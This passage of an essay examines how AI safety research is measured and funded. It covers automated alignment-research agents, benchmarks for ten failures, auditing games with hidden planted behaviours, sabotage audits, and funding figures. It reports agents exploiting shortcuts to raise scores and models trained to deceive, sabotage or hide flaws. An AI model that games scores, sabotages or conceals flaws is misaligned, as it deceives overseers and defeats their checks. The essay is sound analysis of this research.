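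The comparison with people is uneven. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, and they were tuning old methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked, so part of the 0.97 may come from selecting attempts that happened to do well on that test. The agents also found shortcuts that raised the score without solving the problem. The researchers disqualified the shortcuts they detected, but they had not predicted any of them.

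A fairer test is whether the methods work on other problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 at checking mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging computer code. The code score was still about twice the best human-tuned result. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

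The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic had released, using the company's own training system. The result improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78. They suspect they applied it badly, because they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. A single trial is weak evidence that such methods fail on large models, but there is no evidence yet that they succeed. A funder who saw only the score of 0.97 would probably have expected a much larger improvement.

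Anthropic acknowledges that the problem it chose is unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. The experiment shows how much a clear measure can speed up a search for methods, but it provides little evidence about alignment problems that have no such measure.

### Ten familiar failures

Researchers at Anthropic next applied the approach to misbehaviour that benchmarks already covered. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents ten kinds of failure to reduce. The study was first published in August with a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

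For each benchmark, they calculated how far a method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A method that raises a model's honesty from 40 per cent of cases to 70 per cent has closed half the gap. They then took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks for the same failure. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average is 53 per cent but its geometric mean is zero. This works like Almudi and colleagues' veto axiom and prevents an agent from scoring well by fixing only the easiest benchmark.

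Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method trained a small open model for up to about half an hour on one chip. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
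| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
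| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The benchmarks and the models differ from row to row, so these figures do not show that reward hacking is nearly solved or that sycophancy is the hardest problem.

Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. This depended on giving the agents several benchmarks to improve, because methods they developed on only one did not carry over to the hidden ones. The gains also held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

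A separate audit used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents difficult situations and talks to the model under test. A judge then scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every kind of failure and conversation length. The audit scores are stronger evidence than the benchmark scores because nobody had used the audit to develop or choose the methods. Still, the agents, the code reviewer, the auditor and the judge were all versions of Claude, so they might have overlooked the same things.

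To protect general ability, Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But the samples were so small that a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points could pass. The best methods made models worse at following instructions for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check could rule out a collapse but could not show that general ability was unchanged.

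### The comparison with researchers' ideas

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures and got up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

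The researchers had only one attempt, though, and could not try again after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best of many favours methods that scored well by luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, partly because the score is a geometric mean, which is zero if one of the benchmarks does not improve. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

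In a better-controlled test of whether human ideas were a useful starting point, the researchers ran the agents 30 times with a human idea to develop first and 30 times without one, on the same failures and models. The two sets of runs reached similar scores. At least for problems with good benchmarks, the agents' ability to keep testing seems to have mattered more than who supplied the first idea.

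Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much more capable system. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best result, which used only about 2,400 training examples, closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This time the agent was trying to improve the Petri score, so Petri no longer provided a separate check.

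Researchers already knew how to recognise all ten failures. When a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, agents have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

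### Auditing games

Auditing games measure how well investigators can find a model's hidden flaw without being told what it is. Another team trains the model to have the flaw, so that team can say for certain whether the investigators are right. In a game that Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025, the model secretly tried to do whatever would earn a high rating from the software that scores models during training. Three of the four teams of human investigators worked this out.

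People can play a particular game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* by using AI agents, which can start again with no memory of earlier attempts. A single agent solved the same game in 13 per cent of runs, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Researchers can now test a new investigative tool by running the agents many times with and without it.

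*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) argued that this could give one part of alignment research the kind of measure that other AI researchers take for granted. An engineer who wants models to run faster can time them, but alignment researchers often cannot say exactly what their goal is or whether they are getting closer to it. According to Marks, this makes it hard to bring new people into the field and to tell which lines of work deserve more investment. It also leaves researchers dependent on a few leading figures, who disagree with one another. A funder would face much the same problems in a surge without a measure.

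Marks proposed that the job of an auditing researcher should be "to build tools which increase auditing agent performance" on a standard set of test models. He noted that Anthropic then had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, which had taken 8 to 12 person-months to make. Researchers would need many more, and would have to keep updating them as AI systems changed. Anthropic has since released an open copy of its test model.

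In February 2026, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger set of test models available. It has 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents that described it. One model in each pair then had stronger training against confessing than the other.

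An investigating agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI model writes many openings for the tested model to continue | 58.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

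Some tools made the agent worse. For instance, one tool pressured models to be honest, but they often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. A researcher who judged the tool only by whether it produced confessions could have thought it useful, so the auditing game exposed the kind of flaw Marks had hoped it would.

But the results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the test models. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51 per cent of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded only 22 per cent of the time, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Researchers who used only the easier models would have thought they were making good progress.

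Average scores can also hide what an audit has found. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A human auditor working with an automated one correctly identified the models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company. The automated auditor alone missed some of them. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage, but these were lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations.

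### The dispute between Marks and Ngo

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, strongly disagreed in the comments on Marks's essay. Ngo argued that the greatest scientific advances replace old ways of describing the world, so no existing measure can compare the new theory with the old one. He also argued that the larger the advance, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. For example, predicting which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would solve would have been about as hard as devising the theory. Ngo thought that if physicists after Galileo had worked only to improve some agreed measure, they would have missed most of what came later, because they could not have known which measure to choose.

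Ngo also thought several of the things Marks complained about were healthy. In Ngo's view, new researchers should be unsure what to work on, because the subject is confusing. Their job is to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and a target designed by someone else may distract them from it. Ngo blamed the alignment problem partly on the habit of trying to improve metrics, which has let developers build powerful AI systems without deeply understanding how they work.

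Marks replied that measurement and understanding can support each other, since one good way to show that an insight is real is to solve a problem nobody else can. Physicists did this in 1945 when they built a bomb far more powerful for its weight than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He accepted that a major change in theory could make a target obsolete, but he thought this objection applied to any concrete problem set in advance, whether or not it came with a number. If Ngo thought finding planted flaws was a bad problem to set, Marks wanted him to argue that directly.

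They agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, as the ten-team example also suggests. Marks emphasised that he was proposing one specific metric after a lot of technical work, not asking everyone to invent metrics. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether anybody understands alignment well enough yet to choose a good metric.

The history of speech recognition gives each of them some support, since DARPA's shared test helped spread the statistical approach but did not create it. An auditing game could likewise help spread a new way of looking inside models. It would help less with the kind of advance Ngo has in mind, because a new theory would improve results in the game only if it helped someone find a flaw that the designers had thought to plant.

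### Planted flaws and natural ones

An auditing game is a valid measure only if planted flaws resemble the ones that arise by accident. Marks wrote that it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence of progress came from planted flaws. He suggested also testing agents on public models with known problems, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. Researchers could then see whether an agent found a natural flaw that somebody had already noticed, but not how many others it had missed.

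Other commenters on the essay had further doubts. One pointed out that today's models are bad at keeping secrets, so an auditor can learn a lot just by talking to them, but did not expect this to work on the systems that would be most dangerous. Another would hesitate to trust a new model even if auditors found planted flaws every time, because a capable system might exploit whatever the auditors could not see.

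Planted flaws may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of the model, while a natural flaw might be spread more widely.

They can also mislead in the opposite direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined what planting a flaw does to the rest of a model. They retested 80 published models that followed a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The quality of the models' ordinary conversation had fallen to 86 per cent of the original model's. Planting the same rules by a different training method recovered much of the lost quality.

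This damage seems to affect how well auditing tools work. In another set of 19 models, Wang and colleagues used a tool that reads the predictions forming in a model's middle layers. It revealed the planted behaviour more often in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool might therefore look useless because researchers tested it on a damaged model. Nineteen models are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason to check what else has changed in a test model before using it to rank tools.

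Wang and colleagues recommend measuring whether a test model has kept its general abilities and still writes and reasons naturally, as well as whether it shows the planted behaviour. They also repair some of the damage by averaging the trained model's internal settings with the original's, but using too much of the original weakens the planted flaw. Their approach assumes that a realistic flawed model would otherwise be much like the original. A flaw that developed during ordinary training might come with many other changes, and researchers could check this only on models whose natural flaws they already knew about.

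## What limits the growth of AI safety research

Better measures of success would be most useful to funders with new money to give, and funders of AI safety research now have a lot of it. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that donors gave the field about $9m in 2017. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is on track to commit more than a hundred times as much in 2026.

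### The size of the surge

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and expects to commit over $1bn in 2026. That would be a sixfold rise in two years, whereas NASA's budget took five years to rise eightfold. Some of the grants run for several years. They cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people into the field), so not all of the money pays for research. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports over $1bn for 2025, but that figure covers all of Coefficient's causes, including global health and farm animals.

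Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, of $160m, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says only $108m is certain, and the other $52m depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, will get more than $70m over two years. Epoch AI will get $68m over three years, mainly to track AI progress and its economic effects, which may be useful for safety but does not by itself make any system safer.

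The *AI safety funder bulletin* compares the main philanthropic funders. Many of its figures are best guesses, with some double counting.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |

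The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because the bulletin counted a different set of grants. The estimate for Longview is twice the amount it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's total includes work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

Some of this money pays for advocacy. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports a total of $34.33m for that year's round. The priorities of the fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, include liability laws and speed limits for AI as well as technical work. Lobbying has clearer endpoints than alignment research, such as whether a bill passes, so a funder could have good measures of success for lobbying but none for alignment research. The philanthropic totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety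 teams.

Government spending is smaller. Britain's science ministry planned to give AISI £66m in 2025/26 and then £60m a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain its current work (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised it another £120m, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News). AISI also tests companies' models, so not all of its funding goes to research.

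Much larger sums may follow when AI companies sell shares to the public. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI at about $220bn, and noted that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports Ransohoff's estimate of $370bn in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give nearly $40bn.

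That total is a projection for all causes. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said wealthy donors have usually given away only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, $370bn would yield $3.7bn to $5.6bn a year. If 5 per cent went to AI safety, the field would gain about $2bn a year on the high projection but less than $300m on the low one. Reich thought the high projection could also be too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within a decade have a reason to spend quickly.

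### How funders choose

Coefficient aims for grants that do at least 2,000 times as much good per dollar as giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In global health, staff can sometimes check such estimates against surveys of the people the grants were meant to help. In AI safety, according to an 80,000 Hours article, grantmakers mostly combine personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the article draws on interviews with Coefficient staff, so this is close to the funder's own description.

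Grantmakers also judge applicants' character and record, often by asking people who have worked with them. They may release money in stages or attach conditions. The conditions on Resolution's funding concern hiring and computing power, which Coefficient can check, but they do not measure whether Resolution has made any AI system safer. Coefficient has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the main investigator, and a $10m grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman took 12 days from the first conversation.

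AISI runs a more formal competition called the Alignment Project. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the competition received over 800 applications and shortlisted 101 for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60. The project has raised £27m, partly from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

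Other funders pool their judgements on Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026. Donors there can see evaluators' recommendations, decide whose advice to follow and split the cost when they want to fund the same project. Evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money that donors entrust to them. This rewards them for being trusted, which should depend on good judgement but may also depend on reputation. The platform's founders write that there are "very few reliable proxies" for telling good grants from bad ones, and even fewer that are hard to game.

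Pooling evaluators' opinions helps most when they form those opinions separately. On the funding platform Manifund, a donor who gave $150,000 to an AI safety group in Sydney said his view was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". His colleagues may well have been right, but a view based so heavily on theirs adds little evidence.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI had already tried something like an internal funding surge. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team's goal was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by that July. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and have many copies of it do the work.

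Like Kennedy's, OpenAI's announcement set a deadline, but it gave no test for whether the team had met it. OpenAI wrote that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. That is a reasonable standard for a scientific claim, but those researchers had not agreed on what would convince them. OpenAI also said it had increasingly useful measures of progress, and the team did produce one, the "performance gap recovered" score for weak-to-strong training.

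The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told *Fortune* that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the promised 20 per cent. OpenAI said that spreading the researchers across the company would help it meet its safety goals.

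Leike did not list a lack of measures among his reasons. If the reports are right, the team never received the full surge, so its end is weak evidence of what it could have achieved with the money. Measurement may still have mattered indirectly. A product team can point to users and revenue when it asks for chips, while an alignment team without an agreed measure has less evidence to offer. But Leike was describing the company's priorities, and managers who wanted to ship products might have ignored even a good alignment score.

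### The case that measurement is the main limit

Coefficient Giving can count the people it pays and the papers they write, but it has no figure for how much an extra $10m has reduced the risk from AI. It describes the dollar totals of its grants as a proxy for the number of good opportunities it is finding, but those totals would also rise if grantmakers became less strict. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, thinks investigations across the field have become less rigorous over the past year. That may be a sensible response to urgency, but it makes the totals harder to interpret.

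Without a clear measure of success, funders find it especially hard to decide what to expand. As in the ten-team example, concentrating the money is worthwhile only if the funder picks the best team often enough, and nobody knows how often AI safety funders would. The managers of the Human Genome Project could at least compare sequencing centres by output and cost.

Newcomers have a similar difficulty, and Marks pointed out that it leaves them dependent on a few leading figures. Those figures are hard to find. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* urged Open Philanthropy to hire some of the "very rare people" who can judge conceptual research on its technical merits instead of by credentials. A newcomer with an unusual idea and no credentials may therefore struggle to get money or useful criticism.

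Researchers can also drift towards whatever is easy to score, such as failures that already have benchmarks. Resolution's founders give a related reason for working on theory, which they say has more sources of "ground truth" than "empirical metric climbing". For example, a computer can check whether a proof is correct. But someone still has to judge whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a real AI system, so theorists can also drift towards theorems they know how to prove.

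### The shortage of grantmakers

Funders usually say they lack staff. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full time. If they handled all of the roughly $1.7bn that the five funders in the table expect to give in 2026, each would be responsible for $29m to $58m. Hazell regularly saw promising proposals rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them.

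Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, also complained of a shortage of grantmakers in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). In the comments, the writer Scott Alexander said he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10m. He did not understand why money sat idle for lack of staff when part-time evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund could give money away. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations wanted a wider range of funders, that some extra spending would do good but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and that his staff could not keep rechecking how much each grantee needed.

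Evaluators are scarce partly because the field doesn't have clear measures of success. If there were a valid score that was easy to obtain, one person could compare many more projects, and Alexander and Muehlhauser could argue about the score. But this wouldn't end the shortage. Muehlhauser expected the new staff to spend most of their time working out what the field lacks and finding people to start new organisations, and a benchmark can't rank organisations that don't exist yet.

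### Researchers, models, computing power and ideas

Plenty of people want to enter the field. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, according to Hazell. Experienced people are scarcer, because they have to supervise newcomers and AI companies pay them very well. Resolution will pay far more than most universities and charities, but does not plan to match the shares that leading AI companies offer. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Better measures of success might help junior researchers learn with less supervision, but would not quickly produce researchers with ten years' experience.

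Researchers outside the companies also have limited access to the most capable models. They can talk to these models but usually cannot retrain them or study their internal activity. For example, only Anthropic could try its automated researchers' method on Claude Sonnet 4. Grants that pay for chips don't give researchers permission to experiment on a company's model. Funders could respond by supporting work that needs only open models, but this would again steer research towards what is convenient.

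Extra funding can relieve a shortage of computing power more easily than a shortage of time. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, and Resolution will spend part of its grant on chips and access to AI models, though not on large training runs of its own. But new organisations need months to hire people and make plans, and Coefficient thinks AI could transform the world within a few years. Better measures of success would also take time to develop, so the shorter the time available, the weaker the case for holding back money until they exist.

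Funders disagree about whether good ideas are scarce. Peter Favaloro, while making technical grants at Open Philanthropy, saw a lack of grantmaking staff as a constraint but was also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. Hazell wrote in 2026 that the field was far from being limited by money or ideas. The Alignment Project turned down more than nine in ten applicants, which could mean that most of the ideas were weak or that its £27m was too little. Outsiders cannot tell which without an agreed way to judge the rejected ideas.

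The main limit has also changed before. *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* reported in 2023 that grantmakers had gone from having money left over to having too little within a month or two. The evidence was mostly word of mouth, but if the change was real, the field's measures of success cannot explain it, because they did not get better or worse in two months.

### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

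The doubling of the NIH budget shows how a field can spend new money and still be harmed by how the money arrives. Congress raised the budget from about $14bn in 1998 to about $27bn in 2003. NIH had no single measure of medical progress, but it had thousands of experienced reviewers and many laboratories to fund, so it had no trouble spending the money. Universities put up new buildings and hired researchers who would need grants for years.

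Then the NIH budget almost stopped growing. Suppose a funder supports 100 projects at a time, each lasting four years, so that 25 end and 25 begin every year. If its budget grows by 15 per cent a year for five years, it can start 40 new projects in the first year and 66 in the fifth. If the budget then stays level, it can start only 42 in the sixth year, because projects from earlier years are still using the rest. The funder has twice its original budget, but if the number of applications stays the same, applicants' chances fall by more than a third in that year. At NIH their chances fell further, because the number of applications for research projects kept rising, from about 24,000 in 1998 to about 46,000 in 2006.

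The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen concluded in 2009 that a steadier increase in the NIH's budget would have been better than a rapid doubling followed by a sudden halt. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared areas of research that received more or less NIH money between 1980 and 2005, partly because of quirks in its funding rules. They estimated that an extra $10m led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. This is evidence that public money can produce useful research without a single overall measure of success, although patents are only a proxy for better health and the estimate is not specific to the doubling.

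AI safety is less able to absorb a surge in funding than NIH was, because it has far fewer reviewers and established laboratories. It may also be more exposed to a sudden stop, because much of the expected money depends on the share prices of two companies, and Resolution is starting with Coefficient as its only funder. Multi-year grants protect individual organisations for a while. But if many of these grants end at about the same time and the new donors have not appeared, the field could have trained a generation of researchers whom nobody can afford to employ.

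### Many bets and cheap research labour

Some philanthropists think that demanding measurable results too early does more harm than good. Reich, quoted in Asterisk, thinks a funder who insists on results within a year undermines philanthropy's ability to take long-term risks. Berger described Coefficient's approach as "hits-based", meaning that perhaps 1 per cent of grants produce all the value the portfolio needs. If each grant had an independent 1 per cent chance of being a hit, a funder making 20 grants would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one hit. With 60 grants, the number in the Alignment Project's first round, the chance would be 45 per cent.

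Funders have good reason to support a variety of approaches while nobody knows which will work. The Alignment Project's grants range from economics to the mathematics of training, and Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP research areas* (2025) lists about 20 subjects, including "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". MATS began as a side project with a $250,000 grant in 2019 and five trainees in its first group, and a strict test of its first-year results might well have ended it. It now trains about 100 people at a time, and over 80 per cent of its former trainees work in AI safety or security.

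Funders still have to recognise which grants have succeeded. They could easily see that MATS was growing and that its trainees were finding jobs, whereas a correct theory of alignment could go unnoticed for years. Berger himself said that much of philanthropy has "painfully weak feedback loops" and defended measurement where it is possible. Funding a variety of projects reduces the need for a measure of success when funders make small first grants, but it helps less in deciding who should get the next $160m.

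Cheap AI research labour could make judging the work the main limit on growth. Suppose an organisation produces 500 results a year and has five senior researchers who can each check 200, so every result gets checked. If AI agents raise the output to 10,000, the researchers can check only a tenth of it, and paying for more agents will not help unless the organisation can sort the results in some other way. An automatic score can do that sorting, but fuzzy research has no such score, so more agents would mostly add to the unchecked work. The claim that measurement limits the return on money is therefore probably becoming more accurate, although the shortage of people is still more immediate.

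### Whether alignment is a problem of Apollo's size

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how difficult AI safety might be, running from "trivial" through the steam engine, Apollo and the P versus NP problem to "impossible". P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Computer scientists have worked on it since 1971, and few would have expected to settle it just by hiring more people.

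AI safety is still much smaller than Apollo was. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists had put less than $5bn into AI safety by mid-2026, and Apollo cost over 60 times as much after adjusting for inflation. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post extrapolated from earlier counts and estimated that about 1,400 people work full time on AI safety. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that this was probably too low, but even three times as many would be about 1 per cent of the number who worked for NASA and its contractors in 1965.

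These comparisons show how much people have spent, not how much alignment requires. If alignment is like making steam engines safe, engineers can make progress through many small precautions, and a few billion dollars a year might be enough. But steam engineers could count boiler explosions, whereas a single catastrophic AI failure might leave nobody able to learn from it. If alignment is like Apollo, the field needs far more money and people, and funders should worry more about how much it can absorb than about overspending. But Logsdon thought the Moon landing required no technological breakthroughs, and many alignment researchers doubt that alignment can be solved without them.

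Researchers who consider alignment close to P versus NP in difficulty expect it to need new theory, which a much larger workforce might not find any sooner. Some of them, including Nate Soares, therefore put more effort into stopping the development of superintelligent AI than into expanding research. P versus NP has a clear measure of success, since a valid proof would settle it. Alignment researchers have not agreed on an equivalent, so they could disagree about how much work remains or whether they have solved the problem.
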